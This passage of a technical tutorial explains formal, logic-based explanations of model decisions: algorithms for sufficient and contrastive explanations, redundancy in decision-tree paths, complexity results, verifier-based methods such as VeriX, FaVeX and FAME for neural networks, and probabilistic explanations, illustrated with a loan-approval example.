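The deletion algorithm makes one call per feature, however short the explanation is. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in AI*, runs it on an OR of four features in which only the last is 1. The algorithm makes four calls, removing the three features that are 0 and keeping the last. With 1,024 features, it would need 1,024 calls to reach an equally short explanation.

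QuickXplain, an algorithm from 2004, tests features in groups. It splits the features in half and uses one call to check whether it can remove a whole half. If it can't, it splits that half again to find the features that have to stay. For the OR of 1,024 features, it needs between 10 and 20 calls, depending on where the 1 is.

QuickXplain loses this advantage when the explanation is long. If every feature is necessary, it can't discard any group of features, and it makes nearly twice as many calls as the deletion algorithm. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out that the worst-case number of calls grows in proportion to the number of features for all the usual algorithms. QuickXplain is therefore most useful when a model has many features but its decisions depend on only a few.

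### Listing every explanation

One sufficient explanation may not be enough. A person contesting a decision may want to know all the reasons for it, and a lender may want to choose the clearest. The duality between sufficient and contrastive explanations gives a way to list all of both. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, describe a loop that uses a SAT solver to propose sets of features:

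- If the proposed set is sufficient, shrink it to a sufficient explanation. From then on, rule out every set that contains this explanation.
- If the proposed set is not sufficient, the features outside it can change the decision. Shrink those to a contrastive explanation. From then on, every proposed set must include at least one of its features.
- Stop when the solver has no set left to propose.

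For the refused applicant, suppose the solver starts with the empty set. It is not sufficient, and shrinking the set of features outside it gives the contrastive explanation {guarantor}, so every later set must include the guarantor. The solver next proposes {guarantor}, which is not sufficient either. Shrinking {job, savings} gives the contrastive explanation {savings}, so every later set must also include savings. The solver proposes {savings, guarantor}, which is sufficient and already minimal. After every set containing it is ruled out, no sets remain to propose, so the loop ends with all three explanations found.

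The loop cannot stop before it has found every explanation. By duality, a sufficient explanation not yet found shares a feature with every contrastive explanation, and because it is minimal, it contains no other sufficient explanation. It therefore meets all the conditions so far, so the solver can still propose it. A similar argument covers contrastive explanations.

The loop can still take a very long time, because the number of sufficient explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. With a decision tree, a program can quickly list all the contrastive explanations because, as Izza and colleagues note, there is at most one for each path that ends in a different class. The program can then work out sufficient explanations from that list.

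### Why a tree's own path can be too long

In a decision tree, the path that an instance follows is a list of conditions that guarantees the class, so decision trees are often considered self-explanatory. Every path is sufficient, but it may not be minimal. One example is a tree for the loan rule that tests the guarantor first, then the job and then savings. It has only three tests, and no tree for this rule could be smaller.

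| Path | Decision | Sufficient explanation |
|---|---|---|
| guarantor | approve | guarantor |
| no guarantor, no steady job | refuse | no guarantor, no steady job |
| no guarantor, steady job, savings | approve | steady job, savings |
| no guarantor, steady job, no savings | refuse | no guarantor, no savings |

Two of the four paths contain an unnecessary condition. If the bank used the applicant's path to explain the refusal, it would tell the applicant that having a steady job was one of the reasons.

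Rearranging the tests cannot solve the problem. Every applicant follows exactly one path, so no applicant can satisfy the conditions of two paths. The only minimal reasons for approval are {guarantor} and {steady job, savings}, and an applicant who has all three satisfies both. No tree can therefore have exactly these two as its approval paths, so every tree for this rule has a path with an unnecessary condition.

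Removing unnecessary conditions from a tree's explanation does not require a solver. The first step is to list, for each path that ends in a different class, the features on which the instance fails the path's conditions. The refused applicant fails the path "guarantor" only on the guarantor, and the path "no guarantor, steady job, savings" only on savings. An explanation must contain at least one feature from each list to keep the applicant off both approval paths, so here it must contain both guarantor and savings.

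A path can contain arbitrarily many unnecessary conditions. Izza and colleagues consider a rule that gives a positive result if at least one of m features is 1. Every tree for this rule has a path on which the first m − 1 features tested are 0 and the last is 1. The path has m conditions, but the last one alone is sufficient for the positive result.

They also measured the problem in practice, using two programs that learn trees from data. On average, 32.1% of paths contained something unnecessary in trees from IAI, which aims for interpretable trees, and 46.9% in trees from ITI, an older program. In some trees, the figure exceeded 85%. Both averages are much lower than the 80% that Marques-Silva and Ignatiev wrote is often exceeded. Only three of the 30 datasets tabulated for IAI reached 80%, and one of the 30, on lending, had 73%. Izza and colleagues also list 24 trees published as teaching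 examples in textbooks and surveys, and each has at least one such path.

Even decision trees proved to be the best trade-off between accuracy and size can have paths with more tests than are needed to explain the prediction. One such tree predicts the result of a tic-tac-toe game from five squares of the board, and six of its eight paths include unnecessary tests. One path tests all five squares, although the two right-hand corners are enough to determine the prediction. The difference can be greater in large trees. In one for thyroid data, a path of 40 tests was reduced to explanations of five or six features.

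A path has one advantage over a list of the instance's exact values, because its conditions can be ranges. In a tree that predicts reoffending, the path for a 20-year-old with two earlier offences and no juvenile crimes tests all three features. The condition on juvenile crimes is unnecessary, and dropping it leaves the explanation "two earlier offences, aged 25 or under". This covers many more people than "two earlier offences, aged 20", with the same guarantee.

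### How hard the problem is for each model

A task takes *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. Such tasks are usually manageable. The table shows which explanation tasks take polynomial time.

| Model | One subset-minimal sufficient explanation | Smallest sufficient explanation | Smallest contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
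| Decision tree | polynomial | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Naive Bayes, two classes | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Monotonic model | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Tree ensemble (forest or boosted trees) | hard: each sufficiency test is coNP-complete | Σ₂-hard | NP-hard |
| Neural network with ReLU units | hard: each sufficiency test is coNP-complete | Σ₂-hard | NP-hard |

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues proved the results for neural networks and for the smallest explanations of trees, using models with yes-or-no features. Bassan, Huang and Katz report in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) that later work extended the hardness results to tree ensembles.

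No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most researchers believe none exists. Some explanations may therefore take far too long to compute, and it is difficult to predict which. Typical explanations may still be quick to compute, and the difficulty of the problem does not make an answer less certain. A coNP-complete test has the same practical drawback. A counterexample is easy to check once found, but proving that none exists can be hard.

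A user of the deletion algorithm can therefore set a time limit for each solver call. If the solver runs out of time, the algorithm keeps the feature it was testing. The final set is still sufficient, but it may contain unnecessary features.

Σ₂-hard (pronounced "sigma-two-hard") problems are harder still. A single run of a neural network shows whether a proposed two-feature change would reverse its decision. Checking a proposed two-feature sufficient explanation of the same decision is already hard, because it means ruling out a counterexample among all possible inputs. Finding a smallest explanation means searching through many proposals, each of which needs such a check. For a network or forest, this is a much harder problem than finding a subset-minimal explanation.

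Sufficient explanations are easy to compute for naive Bayes models because these models work like a points system. They multiply one probability per feature, as if the features were independent, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With two classes, the decision depends on whether the total passes a threshold. Suppose an approved applicant's total is 10 points above the threshold, and changing each of four features could lower the total by at most 6, 5, 4 and 2 points. Letting the last two features vary could lower it by 6 points, which preserves the approval, but letting the 5-point feature vary as well could lower it by 11, which might not. The smallest sufficient explanation therefore has two features. The smallest contrastive explanation contains the features worth 6 and 5 points, because changing both can reverse the approval.

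In a monotonic model, increasing a feature never makes the result worse. For example, extra savings never hurt an application. To test whether some features are sufficient for a refusal, one sets all the others to their most favourable values and runs the model once. If the result is still a refusal, everyone with the same values for the tested features would also be refused.

Finding the smallest explanation can be NP-hard. For example, a lender might have a long list of pairs of documents, such as "passport or driving licence" and "driving licence or tax return", and approve anyone who can supply at least one document from every pair. Finding the fewest documents that would get approval for someone who has none is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. Finding the fewest documents that guarantee approval for someone who has them all is the same problem.

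### Running times and tools

Computing an explanation for a single tree takes negligible time. Izza and colleagues ran their algorithms on a laptop with a dual-core processor. For the IAI trees, which were at most six levels deep, an explanation took 0.003 seconds or less on average for every dataset they tabulated. For the larger ITI trees, the longest average was 0.11 seconds. IAI took 70 seconds on average to learn a tree, while finding the unnecessary conditions on its paths took 0.06 seconds.

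One of the two algorithms searches the tree directly. The other uses Horn constraints, which are if-then rules with a single conclusion, and programs can process these rules quickly. The Horn algorithm also accepts background knowledge in the same form, such as "if guarantor, then savings", and still runs in polynomial time.

Tree ensembles are hard to explain in theory, but solvers handle many of them well. Izza and Marques-Silva proved that even deciding whether a set of features is a sufficient explanation for a random forest is Dᴾ-complete. Problems in this class combine two hard questions, here whether the set is sufficient and whether removing any one feature would make it insufficient. Their SAT-based method still handled forests of the sizes common in practice, and it significantly outperformed existing heuristic methods on the vast majority of examples. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev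 report that it was faster than Anchors, among other methods. They also report that newer MaxSAT-based encodings brought significant improvements for boosted trees.

Another approach does most of the computation once per model instead of once per decision. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) converts a forest into logical circuits from which a program can extract explanations. The conversion succeeded for forests of at least 50 trees on 12 of 19 datasets. Such a conversion can grow exponentially in the worst case, but it may be worthwhile for a lender that has to explain thousands of decisions by the same model.

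PyXAI is a Python library for explaining tree models. Its documentation page *Sufficient Reasons* lists subset-minimal explanations for boosted trees as still under development and recommends "tree-specific reasons" instead. These are also guaranteed to be sufficient, and they are much faster to compute because the method finds each tree's worst output separately and adds the results.

The drawback is that the trees' worst cases may never occur together. Suppose one tree outputs 3 for applicants with savings and −1 for those without, and a second tree does the opposite. Every applicant gets a total of 2, but adding the two worst outputs gives −2. The method would keep savings in the explanation even though savings make no difference. It is useful for PyXAI users to check which type of explanation they are getting, because every feature is guaranteed to be necessary only in a subset-minimal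 one.

### What this means for choosing a model

Before training a model, an organisation that has to explain every decision promptly should consider how long the explanations will take to compute. For decision trees, naive Bayes and monotonic models, a subset-minimal explanation can be computed in predictable time. With a random forest or boosted trees, the organisation should test the solver on the actual model with realistic cases, and decide in advance what to send if the solver exceeds the time limit. Neural networks are the riskiest choice. In 2022, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev listed them among the models that still lacked efficient methods.

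The best choice of model also depends on the questions people will ask. Barceló and colleagues found that neither trees nor linear models, which add up weighted features, are easier in every respect. Finding the smallest sufficient explanation takes polynomial time for linear models but not for trees. Counting how many inputs with certain values get a given class is easy for trees but hard for linear models. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev note that it is also quick to check whether gender appears in any explanation of a refusal by a tree, but this is Σ₂-hard for models written as an arbitrary "or" of "and" conditions.

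None of this measures whether a person can understand the model, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that it does. One of the trees Izza and colleagues tested has 9,969 nodes, too many for anyone to read as a flowchart. One of its predictions follows a path 48 steps long, but an explanation for that prediction has only nine features. The practical case for such a tree is that a program can quickly find those nine features and prove that they are enough to determine the prediction. The organisation should therefore send out the computed explanation instead of the path.

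## Explaining neural networks with verifiers

An image classifier treats each pixel as a feature, so even a 28-by-28 greyscale image of a handwritten digit has 784 features. A sufficient explanation, as defined so far, has to guarantee the class whatever values the other features take. This is too strict for images. Suppose an explanation of why a network classifies a digit as a 1 leaves out a few dozen background pixels. The network would still have to output 1 even if someone painted those pixels white and turned the 1 into a 7. An explanation that meets this requirement may have to include most of the pixels.

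Letting every free pixel go from black to white also requires too much computation. A ReLU unit is linear as long as its input stays on one side of zero, so a solver must consider separate cases only for units whose input can cross zero. Far more units can cross when the free pixels have their full range.

### Limiting how far the other pixels can move

The usual remedy is to let the other features vary only slightly. If brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), one chooses a number ε (epsilon), such as 0.05 or 5%. A set of features A is sufficient within ε when

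∀x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ A) ∧ (|xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ε for every i ∉ A) → κ(x) = c.

This is the earlier definition with the set of inputs X shrunk to a box around the instance. A sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, so the deletion algorithm still works. Researchers call these sets robust or distance-restricted explanations.

The choice of ε determines what the explanation guarantees. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) show this in *VeriX* with an image of a 0. At ε = 1%, all the pixels can vary at once without changing the class, so the explanation is empty. It still guarantees something about the image, but it doesn't single out any pixels. At ε = 100%, a free pixel can take any value, and the explanation must include far more pixels. At intermediate values, the pixels that have to stay fixed trace the shape of the 0. Wu and colleagues suggest showing the user a colour map of how the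 explanation changes with ε.

A set that is sufficient at 10% is also sufficient at 5%, because the smaller box lies inside the larger one, but the reverse is not always true. A pixel outside the explanation can still change the class if it moves by more than ε, so an explanation needs to include its ε. Small values of ε suit camera noise or a change in the light, but they make less sense for a loan application, because an applicant either has a guarantor or doesn't.

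### What a verifier does

A verifier takes a network, an instance, a list of features that can vary and a value of ε. It tries to determine whether the *margin*, the predicted class's score minus the highest score of any other class, stays positive throughout the box. If it does, the predicted class cannot change within the box.

Suppose a tiny network has one input x, which can vary between −1 and 1, and its margin is

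1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The verifier starts by *bounding*. Each ReLU term is at most 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This doesn't settle the question, because the bound is negative but no actual input makes both terms equal 1.

The next step is *branching*, which splits the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, the second ReLU term is 0 and the margin is at least 0.5. If x is below 0, the first term is 0 and the margin is again at least 0.5. The margin is positive in both cases, so the verifier has proved that the class cannot change.

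Better bounds can make branching unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, so the margin is at least 0.5. CROWN, a widely used method, computes linear bounds like these layer by layer. They are quick to compute on a GPU but tend to become looser as the network gets deeper.

While a verifier computes bounds, it searches for a counterexample by running the network on promising inputs. Because the number of cases can grow exponentially, practical verifiers have a time limit. A query can therefore return "proved", "counterexample found" or "unknown". As before, the deletion algorithm can treat "unknown" as "not proved" and keep the feature.

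### VeriX and VeriX+

VeriX runs the deletion algorithm with a verifier called Marabou, limiting each query to 300 seconds. The size of an explanation depends heavily on the order in which VeriX tries to free the pixels. VeriX changes each pixel on its own, measures how much the network's confidence moves, and starts with the least sensitive pixels. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this order gave explanations averaging 180.6 pixels at ε = 5%, compared with 294.2 for a random order. An explanation took about 175 seconds. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, explanations averaged 357.0 pixels at ε = 0.5% and took 854 seconds.

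Explanations of digits often include black background pixels. Classifying a digit as a 2 depends on certain pixels not being white, since white there could make it a 0 or a 3. A method that highlights only the pen strokes would miss these pixels. VeriX also provides a counterexample for each pixel it keeps, unless the query ran out of time. The counterexample is an image with a different predicted class that differs from the original only in that pixel and the freed ones, by at most ε.

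Wu and colleagues also tested Anchors, the sampling method that produces rules. They placed the pixels in each Anchors explanation on up to 1,000 other images. The predicted class stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 traffic signs. They compare this with a 100% success rate for VeriX, but VeriX's guarantee covers only changes of up to ε, and replacing the whole background is a much harsher test.

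Replacing Marabou with a verifier that only computes bounds shows what branching contributes. MNIST explanations grew from 180.6 to 330.8 pixels, and the average time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. Bounds alone are often enough when the box is small. On GTSRB, where ε was ten times smaller, the explanations grew only from 357.0 to 385.2 pixels, though the average time did not fall.

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeriX+, which ranks pixels by a bound instead of a trial change. For each pixel, it computes how low the predicted class's score could fall if that pixel alone varied by ε, and it frees the pixels that could lower the score least first. It also tests pixels in batches, halving a batch when the proof fails, and checks the most likely rival classes first, because they are most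 likely to yield a counterexample. For a convolutional network on GTSRB, the average explanation shrank from 569.0 to 355.8 pixels, and the time fell from 1,898 to 251 seconds. For one on MNIST, the time fell from 439 to 42 seconds, but the explanations barely shrank.

The length of an explanation can help identify wrong predictions. For one MNIST network, explanations averaged 177 pixels when the prediction was right and 399 when it was wrong. A longer explanation means that fewer pixels can be proved harmless to change slightly, so it is a sign that the network's decision is fragile. Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect wrong predictions from the explanation's length and the network's confidence. It was right 82% of the time on digits and 73% on traffic signs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

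### FaVeX: separating what matters from what is unsettled

Treating "unknown" as "not proved" works badly on larger networks, where most queries run out of time. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, propose sorting the features into three groups:

- *invariant* features, which the verifier has proved can vary together without changing the class
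- *counterfactual* features, for which it has found a counterexample
- *unknown* features, for which it ran out of time

The explanation consists of the counterfactual and unknown features. The main change from the standard method is that an unknown feature remains free to vary in later queries instead of being fixed at its original value.

They illustrate the difference with a small network trained on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which has nine features. They set ε to 0.6 and test the features in order:

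| Feature | Standard method | Three-way method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | proved, so free | proved, so free |
| 6 | counterexample, so keep | counterexample, so keep |
| 7 | time limit, so keep | time limit, so unknown |
| 8 | proved, so free | counterexample, so keep |
| 9 | time limit, so keep | counterexample, so keep |

The standard explanation is {6, 7, 9}, with no indication that feature 7 or 9 might be unnecessary. The three-way explanation is {6, 7, 8, 9}, with only feature 7 marked as unknown. The results for features 8 and 9 differ because feature 7 can now vary too, which makes the box larger and counterexamples easier to find.

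De Palma and colleagues consider the counterfactual features the more informative part of the explanation, but these features are not proved to be necessary. The standard run had already proved that feature 8 can vary along with features 1 to 5, as long as feature 7 stays fixed. Feature 8's label in the second run means only that changing it together with the free and unknown features can change the class. The shorter set {6, 7, 9} is also sufficient.

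Their program, FaVeX, saves time in three ways. It tests features in batches until a query about a single feature fails, then tests them one at a time, because further large batches are unlikely to succeed. It reuses the case splits from the previous query, which usually differs by only one feature. When it searches for a counterexample, it starts from the most promising input of the previous search and changes only the new feature. This last step accounted for most of the gain on several of the small networks.

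The following averages are over 100 test images per dataset, on networks with 20 or 100 ReLU units. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. The one-at-a-time method works like VeriX and the batch method works like VeriX+, but all three methods used the same verifier.

| ReLU units | Dataset and ε | Explanation size | One at a time | Batches | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | MNIST, 0.1 | 70.9 | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s |
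| 20 | GTSRB, 0.05 | 352.3 | 518 s | 345 s | 26 s |
| 100 | MNIST, 0.2 | 82.7 | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s |
| 100 | GTSRB, 0.1 | 287.0 | 688 s | 477 s | 30 s |
| 100 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 204.2 | 468 s | 198 s | 14 s |

FaVeX was up to 16 times as fast as the batch method, with explanations of the same size.

The larger tests used two convolutional networks, CNN-3 with about 24,600 ReLU units and CNN-7 with about 230,000. Both had been through a type of training that makes them robust to small changes and easier to verify. Each query had a limit of 60 seconds. FaVeX computed both kinds of explanation:

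| Network, dataset and ε | Method | Counterfactual | Unknown | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST, 0.25 | standard | 0 | 247.8 | 45 min |
| | three-way | 160.3 | 94.4 | 10 min |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 0 | 461.0 | 150 min |
| | three-way | 210.4 | 251.7 | 19 min |
| CNN-7, MNIST, 0.25 | standard | 0 | 452.0 | 239 min |
| | three-way | 207.3 | 249.3 | 74 min |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10, 16/255 | standard | 0 | 730.7 | 425 min |
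| | three-way | 467.0 | 266.3 | 109 min |

The standard method found no counterexamples on these networks. Every feature in its explanations was included because a query timed out, so the user learns nothing about which features matter. The three-way explanations are less than 3% longer, take much less time to compute and include hundreds of counterfactual features.

These results are impressive for formal methods, but the explanations are long. On CNN-7, an MNIST explanation contains on average 457 of the 784 pixels, or 58%. The CNN-7 figures are averages over only three images, and those for CNN-3 over ten. The speed-up over earlier algorithms is also smaller on large networks. For three-way explanations on CNN-7, FaVeX took 44% less time than testing pixels one at a time on MNIST, but only 5% less on CIFAR-10. Reusing case splits, which helped on the small networks, made little difference.

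### FAME: freeing many pixels with one calculation

The methods so far make many separate queries and depend on a good order for the pixels. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids both by using *abstract interpretation*, which replaces a complicated program with a simpler description that covers everything the program could do. In FAME, the description is a set of linear bounds from CROWN. If the bounds show that the class cannot change, it cannot change in the real network either.

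Two pixels can each be harmless on their own but change the class together, so testing pixels separately and freeing all those that pass isn't safe. Linear bounds solve this because the pixels' effects add up. Each rival class has a limit on how much its score can rise before it might overtake the predicted class, and the bounds give the most each pixel could add to that rise. FAME can free any set of pixels whose combined contributions stay within the limit for every rival class.

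The paper gives an example with three features and two rival classes:

| | Cost for class 1 (budget 10) | Cost for class 2 (budget 20) | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| Feature 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| Feature 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME starts with feature 3, which uses the smallest share of any budget, and then adds feature 1. The totals are now 5 and 11, both within budget. Adding feature 2 would raise the total for class 1 to 12, which is over budget, so feature 2 has to stay fixed. Finding the largest set is a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard when there are several rival classes, but this simple rule came within nine features of the best answer on average in a single round.

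If all the pixels can vary, the bounds may be too loose to free any of them. FAME therefore computes bounds for a smaller region in which at most m pixels vary at once. After freeing some pixels, it computes new bounds and tries to free more. Finally, it tests the remaining pixels one by one. For a convolutional MNIST network, repeating the bound calculation cut the average explanation from 190.3 to 122.1 pixels.

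The result is minimal only with respect to the bounds. An exact verifier might be able to free more pixels. Boumazouza and colleagues measure this gap by attacking the network to confirm that particular pixels have to stay. The number of pixels left unconfirmed gives the worst case for how many could be superfluous. They then run VeriX+ on the result to find out how many it can actually remove. The table shows average explanation sizes and times, with ε = 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB:

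| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ | Worst-case gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.2 (13.9 s) | 225.1 (8.8 s) | 224.4 (13.7 s) | 44.2 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 159.8 (56.7 s) | 122.1 (5.6 s) | 113.5 (33.8 s) | 104.1 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313.4 (56.2 s) | 332.7 (5.3 s) | 332.7 (9.3 s) | 11.9 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338.3 (185.0 s) | 322.4 (7.4 s) | 322.4 (138.1 s) | 219.6 |

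The worst-case gap greatly overestimates the number of superfluous pixels. For the convolutional MNIST network, up to 104 pixels could have been superfluous, but VeriX+ removed fewer than nine. On three of the four networks, FAME's explanations were shorter than those of VeriX+ alone, even before the final step. This is possible because VeriX+ alone may reach one of the longer subset-minimal explanations. The paper describes FAME's explanations as consistently smaller, but on the fully connected GTSRB network they were 6% longer.

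These four networks are small, and the fully connected ones have only 20 ReLU units each. Boumazouza and colleagues ran a harder test on ResNet-2B, a compact network with two residual blocks (groups of layers whose input is also added to their output). They used 100 CIFAR-10 images with ε = 2/255 and treated each of the 1,024 pixels as one feature, with its three colour values varying together. A single round freed only 5.5 pixels on average, while repeated rounds freed 476.4, or about 46% of the image, in 32 minutes.

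The paper also gives a lower figure, 240.8 freed pixels, for the complete procedure, which is puzzling because the extra step can only free more pixels. Depending on which figure is right, the average explanation has about 550 or 780 pixels. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network, so nobody knows how far either size is from that of a minimal explanation.

### Explanations aimed at one particular mistake

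A self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign for a "no passing" sign is in less danger than one that mistakes it for a 60 km/h speed limit. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a method that lets the user choose which mistake to examine. ViTaX ranks the features by how strongly they affect the score of the chosen class, here "60 km/h". It then uses a verifier to find how many features from the top of the ranking can all vary by ε at once while the score for "stop" provably stays above the score for "60 km/h".

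The usual sufficient explanation fixes the listed features and lets the others vary, whereas a ViTaX explanation does the reverse. On GTSRB, ViTaX listed 30.6 features on average and took 47 seconds, compared with 765.0 features and 1,536 seconds for VeriX. For a given ranking and ε, a longer ViTaX list is a stronger guarantee, since more of the sensitive features can vary safely, although Wang and colleagues present the short lists as an advantage. The guarantee in these experiments also rules out only a switch to the chosen class, so a third class could still overtake "stop".

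A sufficient explanation can also be targeted. The verifier would search only for counterexamples that the network classifies as "60 km/h", and the rest of the deletion algorithm would stay the same.

### From pixels to concepts

Even a short list of pixels can be hard to interpret. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) instead use concepts such as "forest" or "harbour" as the features. They use CLIP, a model trained on images and captions together, to find a direction for each concept in a network's internal representation. They can then erase a concept from an image's representation and see whether the prediction changes. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction no matter which other concepts they erase.

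They applied this to CLIP itself and to the image networks ResNet18 and VGG19, with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. "Forest" alone was sufficient for some correctly classified pictures of deer, and "harbour" alone was sufficient for some pictures of ships. These explanations can show that a network relies on the surroundings instead of the object, which a list of pixels might not make clear.

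With 300 concepts, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations to rule out. The method avoids checking them all by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. Erasing every concept outside the proposed set is then the worst case, so a single run of the network's final layers is enough. Canizales and colleagues support the assumption with experiments but do not prove it. The erasure methods can also disturb concepts that were supposed to stay. The guarantee is therefore conditional, and it covers combinations of erased concepts, not all possible images.

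### From inputs to internal circuits

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the *circuit* behind a behaviour, meaning the internal components of a network that are responsible for it. They usually test a proposed circuit on a sample of inputs, so it may fail on others. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verifiers to find circuits with three types of guarantee:

- The circuit agrees with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs.
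- It still agrees when the values substituted for the other components vary continuously. Such substitution, called patching, is a common way to test circuits.
- The circuit is minimal, in one of several senses.

The first two resemble sufficiency within ε, with the circuit's components in place of the listed features. In experiments on several vision models, the circuits had substantially stronger robustness guarantees than circuits from standard methods.

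### How far this is from a language model

CNN-7, the largest network in the FaVeX experiments, has 17.2 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that explanations still take around an hour per image on networks with tens of millions of parameters, even when the networks are trained to make verification easier. Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, nearly 60,000 times as many as CNN-7.

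Language models are hard to verify for reasons besides their size. The verifiers in these experiments work best on networks made of ReLU units and linear layers, whereas language models also have attention layers, which multiply values computed from different parts of the text. Words also can't vary by ε as pixel values can. A verifier can let the numbers that represent a word vary slightly, but most of the resulting points don't correspond to any word. The VeriX paper describes an earlier method for text classifiers that instead lets each word change to one of its closest neighbours.

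Some guarantees are still available for a language model because they require only running it. Suppose a model sorts loan applications into "approve" and "refuse" and always gives the same answer to the same text. If it refuses an application but approves it after some words are changed, the unchanged words were not sufficient for the refusal. If only four fields can vary and each has ten possible values, 10,000 runs cover every combination. If the model refuses them all, the rest of the application is sufficient for refusal over that set. When there are too many combinations to test, random sampling gives a statistical guarantee. If the model refuses 3,000 independently drawn variants, one can be 95% confident that it would approve fewer than about 0.1% of variants drawn the same way.

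No current verifier can prove that certain words determine a large language model's answer regardless of the rest of the text, or that a circuit matches the whole model over a continuous region. One can still show that no word can be dropped from a proposed explanation, because that takes only one counterexample per word.

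## Shortening explanations without losing track of the guarantee

Exact sufficient explanations are often too long to be useful. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, computed them for random forests on 17 datasets. The explanations averaged 12.3 of the 21 features in the German credit data and 21.5 of the 34 in a dataset of radar signals. Both averages exceed the limit in an old psychology finding that researchers in the field often cite, which is that people can keep about seven items in mind, give or take two.

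Explanations are long partly because a single strange input, even one that hardly matters, can force another feature into them. One remedy is to limit how far the features outside the explanation can vary, as verifiers do for images. Others are to allow a few exceptions, exclude impossible inputs, or replace exact values with ranges.

### Allowing some exceptions

A *probabilistic sufficient explanation* guarantees the class for most inputs instead of all of them. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, require a set of features S to satisfy

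Pr(κ(x) = c | xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ S) ≥ δ.

Among the inputs that agree with the instance on S, at least a share δ (delta) must get the same class as the instance. Setting δ to 1 gives the ordinary sufficient set. Under this definition, all combinations of feature values are equally likely, so the probability of getting the same class is the share of these inputs that do.

The refused loan applicant has a steady job but no savings and no guarantor. The eight possible applicants give these probabilities of refusal:

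| Features fixed | Matching applicants | Refused | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |
| steady job | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| no savings | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| no guarantor | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| steady job, no savings | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| steady job, no guarantor | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| no savings, no guarantor | 2 | 2 | 100% |

If δ is 0.7, {no guarantor} is enough, so the explanation has one feature instead of two. But an applicant without a guarantor who has both a job and savings gets the loan, so the bank can no longer promise that everyone who matches the stated reason gets the same decision. It still can't validly give the same reason for both a refusal and an approval, as long as δ is above one half.

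The probability also depends on which applicants the bank counts. Suppose 80% of the real applicants without a guarantor have both a job and savings. The bank then refuses only 20% of them, so "no guarantor" is a poor explanation, even though it passes the test when all combinations count equally.

Izza and colleagues ran Anchors on a decision tree for skin diseases and measured the precision of its rules over all combinations of feature values. The average precision was 32.9% when Anchors drew its samples from the training data and 87.2% when it sampled all combinations equally. A probabilistic explanation should therefore include its distribution as well as δ.

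### Why removing features one at a time can fail

Fixing one more feature can lower the probability. It is 75% with "no guarantor" fixed but 50% with "steady job" fixed too, because a job makes approval more likely. By contrast, an exactly sufficient set of features stays sufficient when more features are fixed, so the deletion algorithm needs to test each feature only once.

Suppose the algorithm runs with δ = 0.7 and tests savings first, then the guarantor, then the job:

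| Feature taken out | Values that stay | Probability of refusal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| savings | steady job, no guarantor | 50% | put back |
| guarantor | steady job, no savings | 50% | put back |
| steady job | no savings, no guarantor | 100% | leave out |

The result is {no savings, no guarantor}. After removing the job feature, the algorithm could also remove "no savings", because "no guarantor" alone reaches 75%. It doesn't, because it has already tested savings and doesn't test it again.

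Repeating the pass until no more features can be removed solves this problem. The final set is *locally minimal*, meaning that it reaches δ but removing any single feature would bring it below δ. Izza and colleagues' pseudocode for locally minimal explanations makes only one pass, so it can return a set like the one above.

A locally minimal set can still qualify after two features are removed together. For example, suppose a machine has two dials with three settings each and sounds an alarm when exactly one dial is at setting 1. In the case being explained, both dials are at 1, so there is no alarm. Fixing both dials guarantees silence, while fixing only one gives a 1/3 probability of silence. With neither fixed, five of the nine combinations are silent, or 56%. At δ = 0.5, the set of both dials is therefore locally minimal even though the empty set also qualifies.

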